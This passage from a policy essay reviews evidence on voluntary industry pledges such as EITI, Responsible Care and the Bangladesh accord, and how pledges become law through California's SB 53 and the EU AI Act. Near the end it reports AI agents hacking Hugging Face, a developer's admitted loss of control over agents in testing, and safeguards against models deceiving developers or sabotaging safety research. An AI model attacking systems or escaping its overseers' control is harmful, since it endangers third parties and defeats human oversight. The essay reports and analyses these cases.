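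Azerbaijan was among EITI's founding signatories and became a full member in 2009. In October 2014 the board ordered an early validation because it was worried about the treatment of independent groups there. In April 2015 Azerbaijan became the first country to be downgraded from "compliant" to "candidate", the grades used at the time, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a non-profit that works on oil and mining policy.

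Azerbaijan's second validation, in October 2016, again found fault with civil society engagement. The board gave the government four months to remove legal and bureaucratic obstacles. The government changed some regulations in January 2017 and said it had completed every corrective action. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Suspended Over Rights Crackdown* (2017) called the changes superficial and noted that the authorities had just jailed a popular journalist who exposed official corruption. Human Rights Watch was one of 21 groups that had called for suspension.

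The EITI board suspended Azerbaijan on 9 March 2017 at its meeting in Bogotá. EITI's *The Board decided that Azerbaijan did not fully meet the corrective actions* welcomed the country's progress but found the work on civil society incomplete. RFE/RL's *Baku Quits Natural-Resources Group EITI After Suspension* reported that Azerbaijan announced its departure the day after the suspension. The *CESD EITI Assessment Paper*, from an Azerbaijani think tank, quotes Shahmar Movsumov, head of the State Oil Fund, asking EITI to take the country off its list "immediately". Movsumov also chaired the national EITI group, in which civil society was supposed to have an equal voice.

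Meydan TV's *Azerbaijan in Loud Departure from Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* reports that Azerbaijan could have stayed for another validation, due on 26 July, and faced removal only if it failed that one. But Movsumov rejected the validation itself, complaining in bne IntelliNews' *Financing for landmark gas project at risk after Azerbaijan quits EITI* that EITI's mandate had shifted "far from transparency and accountability in extractive industries".

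Observers expected Azerbaijan's departure from EITI to endanger loans for a $40 billion project to pipe its gas to Europe. But the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, Suma Chakrabarti, said the bank was going ahead. APA's *EBRD pushes on with Azerbaijan gas loan* also quotes him as saying that "quite a lot of people" were worried about some of EITI's criteria. The bank approved $500 million for the pipeline that October. EITI's sanction depends on lenders and investors caring about membership, and in this case a major lender largely sided with Azerbaijan.

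The board had also suspended Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Solomon Islands at the Bogotá meeting. Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan remain members and have since been through further validations, while Solomon Islands has left.

### Honduras's slow removal

Honduras joined in 2013 and at first made quick progress. The board suspended it in October 2020 because civil society was not participating adequately. The government then let the work lapse. The country had no national coordinator from December 2021, and the national group met only once in 2023.

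In October 2023 the government of Honduras said it would revive the process. A targeted assessment the next month rated the requirement for companies "mostly met", but those for government engagement, civil society engagement, oversight and planning only "partly met". The EITI welcomed the government's renewed commitment but kept the suspension in place (EITI 2023). The board later gave the country more time.

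By March 2025, a second assessment had lowered the grade for companies and found that Honduras no longer met the requirements for oversight and planning at all. The board removed the country almost four and a half years after its suspension. The failure was mostly not the fault of companies and civil society groups in Honduras, which EITI acknowledged in its announcement still valued the scheme but could not run it without the government.

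### The United States leaves before its first validation

The United States also stopped implementing the Standard in 2017, but EITI had not suspended it. The country had published two reports and withdrew that November, before its first validation. The government said that American law did not fit the Standard's requirements. One difficulty was that companies could decline to disclose their income tax payments. Many did, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, which both publicly supported EITI.

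Unlike Azerbaijan, which left because it rejected a verdict, the United States left before EITI had reached one. It remained a supporting country, so it can encourage other governments to meet the EITI standard without having to publish its own data. Minutes from EITI (2024) still group it with the supporting countries.

### What EITI expects of companies

If an oil company refuses to report its payments, the country's score falls. The national group can try to persuade the company, and the government can pass a law to require it to report, but EITI cannot suspend the company from the scheme in that country.

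EITI has a separate list of expectations for "supporting companies", which join the scheme internationally. The expectations include publicly endorsing EITI's principles, publishing payments to governments, disclosing owners and supporting the publication of contracts. The Saudi mining company Maaden and India's Hindustan Zinc joined in 2025, although neither Saudi Arabia nor India is a member. The secretariat compares companies' public documents with the expectations and publishes the results. A company that does badly faces no automatic consequence comparable to a country's suspension.

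The 2023 Standard (EITI, 2024) expects every company that takes part in reporting, including state-owned companies and those that are not EITI supporting companies, to publish an anti-corruption policy. "Expects" is weaker than "requires", and a country must fulfil expectations only if it is to score the full 100 points on a requirement. In Senegal's case, the board put anti-corruption policies among its recommendations rather than its corrective actions, and still gave company engagement 90 points.

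A technology pledge that borrowed this system would need to score the companies themselves, because grading France or the United Kingdom on how its AI developers behave would pressure a government that may have little control over them.

### Evidence of effects

The effect on disclosure is the easiest to see. Angola's first two reports revealed the scale of its oil-backed loans from Chinese lenders, which stood at $16 billion in 2022. Cameroon's report for 2023 showed that official gold exports were 22 kilograms, while the United Arab Emirates alone recorded importing more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon. The ministry of mines responded with new rules for gold mining. Cameroon produced the report even though it was suspended at the time.

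There is less evidence that EITI reduces corruption. Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016) examined the first 16 countries to reach full compliance, using World Bank data from 1996 to 2014. On most measures of governance and development, those countries did no better during compliance than before it, or than other countries. Corrigan (2014) compared around 200 countries and found that EITI members suffered less of the economic damage often associated with resource wealth, but that membership had little effect on corruption. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), however, found that corruption tends to grow over time in mineral-rich countries and that EITI membership seems to offer some protection against this.

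These studies mostly use broad indices, which may be too crude to detect a change in one ministry. Countries also choose to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways.

EITI's own evidence has similar problems. An independent evaluation of its programme on company ownership found that more than 80 per cent of stakeholders thought the programme had improved laws, awareness and the capacity to use the data. Nine of the 12 countries that received support had proposed or adopted legal reforms. These results are encouraging, but people involved in a programme tend to think well of it, and some of the countries might have pursued the reforms anyway.

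EITI cites research that associates better governance and transparency with stronger tax collection. It has also helped governments forecast their income. One study estimated Guinea's revenue from the Simandou iron ore project at $850 million to $1.7 billion a year at full production before 2035. Such a forecast can help a finance ministry plan, but it does not show that transparency has raised revenue.

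#### Whether transparency is enough

The dispute with Azerbaijan was partly about whether transparency requires only published figures or also critics who are free to use them. If publishing the figures is enough, Movsumov had a point, and EITI should not have judged how the government treated its critics. Sovacool and colleagues suggested that EITI's dependence on a strong civil society was one reason for its weak results, along with its limited mandate, its voluntary nature and resistance from those involved.

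The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* calls for specific, time-bound steps to monitor and respond to threats against civil society. Stricter rules could drive more governments like Azerbaijan's out of EITI, and their citizens would then lose the data as well.

Liberia's experience supports the view that disclosure needs help from other institutions. The board suspended the country in September 2018 over late reports and the lack of a national group, then reinstated it in March 2020, according to African Energy's *Liberia* (2020). A later report identified suspicious transactions involving the petroleum regulator, the revenue authority and the steel company ArcelorMittal's Liberian business. The national group referred them to the country's anti-corruption commission, which had the legal powers needed to investigate them. The referral led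 to plans for a full audit of all mining payments from 2018 to 2025.

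## Whether pledges change what companies do

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, just as countries choose whether to join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), and those that sign usually already differ from those that don't. They may be larger, more careful or facing more public criticism. If they later behave better than companies that didn't sign, the pledge may not be the reason.

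Selection bias can make a pledge look better or worse than it is, because companies choose whether to join. Blackman, in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, expects certification to have limited effects if it mainly attracts firms that already meet the standard, even though those firms would compare well with non-members. Companies with bad records may also join for protection, which lowers the members' average even if the pledge does some good.

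### A worked example of selection bias

Suppose the companies that signed a safety pledge had 10 incidents in the year before it and 7 in the year after. Over the same period, incidents at the companies that didn't sign fell from 20 to 14.

| Comparison | Members | Non-members | What the pledge seems to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at the end | 7 | 14 | Halved incidents |
| Fall in the number of incidents | 3 | 6 | Harm, since members improved by less |
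| Percentage fall | 30% | 30% | Nothing |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the answers differ because each comparison assumes a different number of incidents that members would have had without the pledge. The first assumes 14, the same as everyone else, although members started with half as many. The second assumes a fall of 6, to 4. The third assumes a fall of 30 per cent, to 7.

The percentages are probably the best guide, because better equipment or training tends to prevent a share of a company's incidents rather than a fixed number. But even percentages can mislead without earlier figures. If members' incidents had stayed at 10 a year while non-members' were already falling by 30 per cent a year, the members first improved after the pledge, which may have contributed. If members' incidents had already been falling by 40 per cent a year, their improvement slowed after they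 signed.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, in 1989, after Bhopal. Researchers have been able to study it because the government has required American factories since 1987 to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not their owners belong to any such programme.

The industry's trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves, and a member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When the first major study came out, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

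#### Pollution

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members also improved more slowly. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2.

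The safest reading of this gap is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress. The gap does not prove that joining made companies worse. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, although that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

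Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They used conditions at a company's other factories as an instrument, meaning something that makes the company more likely to join but does not itself change pollution at the factory under study. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nobody had put pressure on that plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership is a plausible cause. This reasoning fails if Dow simply copies its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana.

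Their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to about four years of cuts. Members may have felt safer from criticism and tried less hard to cut pollution, a risk King and Lenox had described.

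#### Accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66. Both estimates show a benefit, but the first is more than four times as large.

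One programme could reduce accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine releases. Companies therefore already want to prevent explosions, and sharing good safety practice helps them do so.

#### Adding outside certification

From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. This gave researchers a better test, because they could compare changes at members' plants with changes at other companies' plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant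 effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough to make a weak pledge effective. They don't rule out a small benefit, and certification may have come too late to add much at companies that had already been members for fifteen years. But studies of this size should have detected a large change in members' conduct.

### ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 has a better record in one influential study. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated how likely each facility was to become certified, taking account of its past violations, inspections and size, then used that estimate to correct the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities.

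The average facility was out of compliance for 11.4 per cent of the time in 2000 and 2001, or about 2.7 months. Certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months. The margin of error is wide, and the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from one week to more than three months.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system catches those caused by ignorance. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing audited facilities with unaudited ones that used the same system. Their result also concerns legal compliance, and a facility can keep its permits in order without polluting less. The evidence on pollution and other measures of environmental performance is less encouraging. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several studies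 that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme had no penalties, and companies could leave at any time. About 1,300 companies joined, and the agency announced that releases of the 17 chemicals it covered had fallen to half their 1988 level by 1994, a year ahead of the target.

Measuring reductions from 1988 overstated the programme's effect, because more than a quarter of the eventual reduction had happened before the programme began in 1991. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, was also already phasing out two of the chemicals. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that releases of those two fell by 86 per cent during the programme, compared with 40 per cent for the other fifteen.

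Economists disagree about how much of the reduction the programme caused, even after these corrections. An early study by Khanna and Damon found that participation reduced releases from chemical companies. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. But according to Bi and Khanna's review, Innes and Sam still found an effect after allowing for changes over time and differences between industries.

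The disagreement is partly about who counts as a participant. The agency counted a whole company if a single factory joined. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 factories, but only 1,033 of those had signed up. In their preliminary results, which cover 12,463 factories, the yearly rate of reduction was 35 per cent higher at factories that took part. Only those that joined in the first year did significantly better than non-participants, so later joiners may have wanted to benefit from the reputation of a programme that others had made successful.

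Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, instead compared 2,034 factories within 197 participating companies. Factories that had made their own commitment did no better than sister factories that hadn't. This is good evidence that a factory's own commitment made little difference, but it cannot rule out an effect on the company as a whole. If a company responded to the pledge by cleaning up every site, all its factories would have improved and the comparison would not have detected the effect.

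### The UN Global Compact and MSI Integrity's review

The UN Global Compact has ten principles covering human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It expels companies that fail to report on them, but it does not check whether the reports are true. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Berliner and Prakash followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental conduct, and improved only on the more superficial ones.

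A company that wants the reputational benefit of belonging to the Compact has a strong reason to behave this way, since writing a policy costs much less than changing a supply chain. Selection could still explain part of the result, because companies facing serious criticism may have been keener to join. Either way, members' reports were a poor guide to their conduct, and anyone who judged the Compact by the number of policies its members adopted would have thought it was working.

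In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multistakeholder initiatives for a decade, reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuses or giving victims a remedy, but it did see value in them as places for learning and building trust.

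The review's most useful finding is that initiatives often excluded affected people from decisions and used monitoring methods that were unlikely to detect abuses. It did not compare members' conduct with that of similar non-members, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, the initiatives reduced harm. Much of its criticism is that good evidence of benefits is missing. This is fair for initiatives that have had years to collect such evidence, but it does not show that they achieved nothing.

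### The Bangladesh factory safety accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working under a voluntary industry code had visited factories in the building, but their audits did not cover whether the structure was sound.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and trade unions signed in May 2013, was a contract rather than a pledge. It required independent engineers to inspect the factories and publish their findings. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

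More than 200 companies eventually signed. By 2021 the engineers had done over 38,000 inspections at about 1,600 factories, which employed about two million people. More than 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections had been fixed, though often much later than planned. Nearly 200 factories had lost the brands' business. The unions took two brands to arbitration. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

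These figures have no comparison group, but they need one less than pollution data do. When an engineer records a missing fire door and a colleague later finds it installed, the inspection is the obvious explanation. It is harder to tell how much the contract's legal force mattered. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no right to arbitration but reported when it closed in 2018 that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. Both schemes sent in outside inspectors and cut off suppliers that refused to cooperate, and both began when the industry was under intense public scrutiny.

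The Alliance also took part in a rare randomised trial, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). Its brands enforced a Bangladeshi law on workplace safety committees at some of 84 factories. The factories that went first were chosen at random, so selection could not explain the difference in results. Enforcement improved compliance with the law and had small positive effects on safety, without reducing wages or productivity. The brands were enforcing an existing legal duty on suppliers that needed their orders, which put them in a much stronger position than a government asking a large company to keep a pledge.

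### Evidence on the main design features

The schemes differ in several ways at once, so nobody can read the effect of a single feature directly from a comparison between them.

| Scheme | Who checks | What a failing member can lose | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Members check themselves | Membership, in theory | Pollution no better, possibly worse; fewer accidents |
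| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Certification | No detectable further change |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | The certificate | Less time in breach of air pollution rules in one study |
| 33/50 programme | Nobody checks members, but releases are public | Nothing | Disputed |
| UN Global Compact | Nobody checks whether reports are true | Membership, for not reporting | Worse on costly matters |
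| Bangladesh accord | Independent engineers | Orders, for a factory; an arbitration case, for a brand | Most hazards repaired |

Outside audits seem to help when the auditor examines what the pledge is meant to change. The accord's engineers inspected beams, wiring and exits. An ISO 14001 auditor examines a factory's management system. A good system can plausibly keep the factory's permits in order, but it is less likely to make the air cleaner. An AI pledge would have the same weakness if auditors only confirmed that a company had a testing procedure.

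The schemes with the worst results had no penalty for bad conduct or never used it. This pattern supports the case for sanctions, but it is not a clean test. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argues that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He also says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise, but the later studies of certification cast doubt on whether the programme has done so.

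Requiring companies to publish data may have produced some of the improvements credited to pledges. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the American chemical industry fell by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied. Non-members contributed to that fall, and they had to publish their figures just as members did. New laws and better technology also played a part, so disclosure does not explain all of the reduction, but it put pressure on companies that would never have signed a pledge.

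A credible threat of law is the hardest feature to assess because it usually applies to a whole industry. Companies that released the 33/50 chemicals, for example, faced new federal air standards whether or not they had joined the program. If members and non-members both clean up to avoid a law, comparing them shows no effect, even though the threat changed what both groups did. The comparison also misses the harm done if legislators drop a more effective law because of a pledge.

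The strength of a pledge's goal also matters. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes an analysis by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine earlier studies and found disappointing results from voluntary programmes. Darnall linked these results partly to weak goals, and said that companies outside a programme sometimes set themselves stronger ones. Resources (2007) reviewed a set of case studies and concluded that voluntary programmes have a role, but found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. A pledge alone is therefore unlikely to produce a major change in companies' behaviour.

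### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The chemical industry's incentives apply to AI developers better than its numbers do. A company can gain by breaking a pledge that no one checks, whether it makes solvents or language models. The contrast between accidents and pollution probably applies too. A developer suffers a direct loss if its most valuable model is stolen, so a pledge on security would match its own interests. It has less to lose from harm that falls mostly on strangers and is hard to trace to a particular model.

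There is no reason to expect a pledge on AI to cut incidents by 69 per cent or raise them by 15.9 per cent. Those estimates depend on data from thousands of factories, years of compulsory reporting and a large group of companies that never joined to compare with those that did. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many industries. AI developers publish nothing comparable to the Toxics Release Inventory, and Wang and colleagues based their scores on what each company chose to disclose.

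The small number of developers also makes a pledge's effect hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. Severe incidents are rare too. If each of twenty developers had a 2 per cent chance of one in any year, one would expect four in a decade without a pledge, and two with a pledge that halved the risk. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Meanwhile the models would have become far more capable, so incidents might rise even if every company had become more careful.

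The American nuclear power industry is closer to AI in its number of companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the small number of companies, to regulation that limited competition between them, and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could act when the institute's own pressure failed. The institute twice gave the commission its findings on a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers, by contrast, compete fiercely, and the hosts of the Seoul summit cannot order any of them to switch off a model.

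Governments could learn more from the next pledge than they have from earlier ones. Before companies sign, an independent body could record what each already does, such as how long it gives outside testers to examine a new model and how many of the faults reported by those testers it fixes before release. The body could repeat this every year and include developers that refused to sign, as far as public evidence allowed.

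It could also choose at random which model releases to audit in depth. Twenty companies are too few for a good experiment, but between them they may release a hundred models in two years. If companies learned of an audit only after choosing their tests for a release, comparing audited and unaudited releases would show whether the audit led them to fix more faults. If they knew in advance that any release might be chosen, they might take more care with all of them. That would be better for the public, but it would make the audits look less effective than they were. The improvement could be detected only by comparing the releases with records from before the pledge.

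## How a pledge can become binding law

A pledge that changes little on its own can still give legislators a text to start from. The quickest way to turn a pledge into a binding duty, known as hardening it, is usually through a contract. For example, a government may hire only ICoCA members, or a pipeline project may adopt the Voluntary Principles. But a contract binds only those who sign it, while a statute can bind every company in a market, including those that refused the pledge. A treaty can oblige many governments to pass such statutes.

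### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California required the largest developers to have safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that such frameworks began voluntarily. Its findings describe them as an industry best practice, but state that not every developer reports consistently or in enough detail.

The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and whose group had revenue above $500 million the year before. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law's definition, however capable it is. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change these thresholds.

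| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish before the Paris summit | Publish, follow and review every year |
| Changes to it | Publish them with reasons | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | No deadline | On or before the day of deployment |
| Outside testers | Explain how they are involved, "if at all" | Summarise their involvement for each new model |
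| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | No such duty, unless the company's own framework includes one |
| Breach | No sanction | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's reporting deadline would have mattered in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google would have had to describe outside testers' role by the day it released the model. Calling the release "experimental" might not have avoided this requirement, because the statute treats a model as deployed once third parties can use it. The statute exempts giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, and a company could try to stretch that exemption to cover a public trial.

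SB 53 leaves out the strictest Seoul promise. It requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but not to stop if they are inadequate. If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, the state can enforce that promise, but the company can also delete it and publish a justification. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because California can fine a developer for missing a precise target that it set itself but has much less to enforce against one that wrote "may consider". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

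#### An early dispute

Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

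OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. OpenAI may always have meant the rule this way, but its explanation would have been more convincing if it had clarified the rule before it had a model to release.

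SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework, so a judge in a lawsuit would have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

#### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A California Assembly summary of amendments shows that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, although a single release could involve several violations.

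It is also uncertain how the state would find out about a breach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to check their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check those claims and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this objection, since it requires reports and protects some employees who raise concerns but doesn't require an audit or give officials a right to inspect a developer.

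In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover this attack either, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason may be that loss of control over a model normally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly's summary shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

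The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. SB 53 could still play a part, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on breaches of other statutes. But the case illustrates that a state may not need a special AI law to sue over a developer's assurances.

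New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which presents compulsory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. California's Attorney General wants to go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a new bill intended to slow AI development. Congress could override all of this, since SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

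### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

In the European Union, the law came before the detailed promises. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies made their commitments in Seoul, so those commitments can't have prompted the Act. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it leaves most of the detail to a code of practice.

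Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from developers, campaign groups and academics. The European Commission and the member states then accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The code brought the companies' voluntary practice into the law. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories that provide the most powerful models must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

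About 25 companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Those eight and xAI, which signed only part of the code, were nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign the code, and no Chinese developer had signed it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

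California enforces whatever a company wrote in its own framework. In Europe, the Commission enforces the Act, and the code sets out what a good framework contains, so a company gains less by writing a vague one. European fines can also be much larger, up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The EU has since given its disinformation code a similar role under the Digital Services Act.

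### Terrorist content after Christchurch

The European Commission proposed EU Regulation 2021/784, which deals with terrorist content online, in September 2018. This was six months before the Christchurch attack and eight months before the Christchurch Call, so the Call did not prompt the proposal.

Voluntary measures preceded the regulation. From 2015, EU ministers and internet companies met in the EU Internet Forum to discuss removing terrorist material. In March 2018 the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that platforms remove such material within an hour of an official referral. Six months later it proposed making the one-hour limit compulsory, because it thought voluntary action had not gone far enough.

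Since June 2022, an authority in any EU country has been able to order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within one hour. A company that persistently ignores such orders can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The regulation protects material published for journalism, research, education or art, much as civil society groups wanted the Call to do.

The Call may have made the regulation easier to pass, since the big platforms had by then publicly accepted that they should act quickly. But negotiators reached agreement in December 2020, weeks after terrorist attacks in France and Austria, and those attacks are at least as good an explanation. A law can also be faster than a pledge. Australia's parliament passed an act on abhorrent violent material three weeks after the Christchurch attack, almost six weeks before governments and companies adopted the Call.

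### Payment disclosure in mining and oil

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) depends on governments agreeing to take part. Campaigners therefore also asked the countries where oil and mining companies are registered or listed to make those companies publish their payments to any government. The United States passed such a law in 2010, the EU in 2013 and Canada in 2014. The EU law covers payments of €100,000 or more and also applies to companies that log primary forests.

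The American law shows that a pledge can take years to become binding even after a legislature has voted. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rule in 2012, but the American Petroleum Institute, whose members included ExxonMobil and Chevron, sued, and a court threw the rule out in 2013. The Commission wrote another in 2016, which Congress cancelled in 2017. A third, weaker version followed in 2020, and companies filed their first reports under it in 2024, fourteen years after the original vote. Both oil companies publicly supported EITI during the lawsuit, so a company's support for a voluntary scheme does not show that it will accept the same duty in law.

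The laws also influenced the voluntary scheme. After American and European legislators required companies to break down their payments by project, EITI began to ask member countries for project-level figures too.

### From a voluntary procedure to the Rotterdam Convention

The trade in hazardous chemicals is one of the clearest cases of a voluntary scheme becoming a treaty. In the 1980s companies in rich countries were still exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with few means of judging the risk. Developing countries and campaign groups wanted a rule of prior informed consent, under which an exporter should ship certain chemicals to a country only if that country's government knew the risks and had agreed to the import.

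The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, addressed to both governments and manufacturers. Governments had dropped prior informed consent from an earlier draft. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued guidelines on the chemicals trade in 1987, again without it. The two organisations added a voluntary procedure to both texts in 1989 and ran it jointly. It worked roughly like this:

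1. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons notified the UN organisations.

2. Experts reviewed the notice, and the organisations sent every participating country a document explaining the risks.

3. A named authority in each country decided whether to allow imports, refuse them or allow them on conditions.

4. The organisations circulated all the decisions.

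5. Governments of exporting countries told their companies, which were supposed to respect the decisions.

By 1998 more than 150 countries had named an authority, and the procedure covered 27 chemicals. But an exporting government had no international legal duty to stop a company from shipping a chemical to a country that had refused it.

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments aimed for full participation in the voluntary procedure by 2000 and raised the possibility of making it binding. The governing bodies of FAO and UNEP authorised negotiations in 1994 and 1995. Delegates held five sessions between March 1996 and March 1998, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention that September. It came into force in February 2004, after 50 ratifications. In the meantime, countries could use the voluntary procedure, which was adapted to the new text.

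#### What made the treaty possible

The negotiators had nine years of experience to draw on. The secretariat, national authorities, forms and list of chemicals already existed, so the negotiators could argue about the weak points of a working system.

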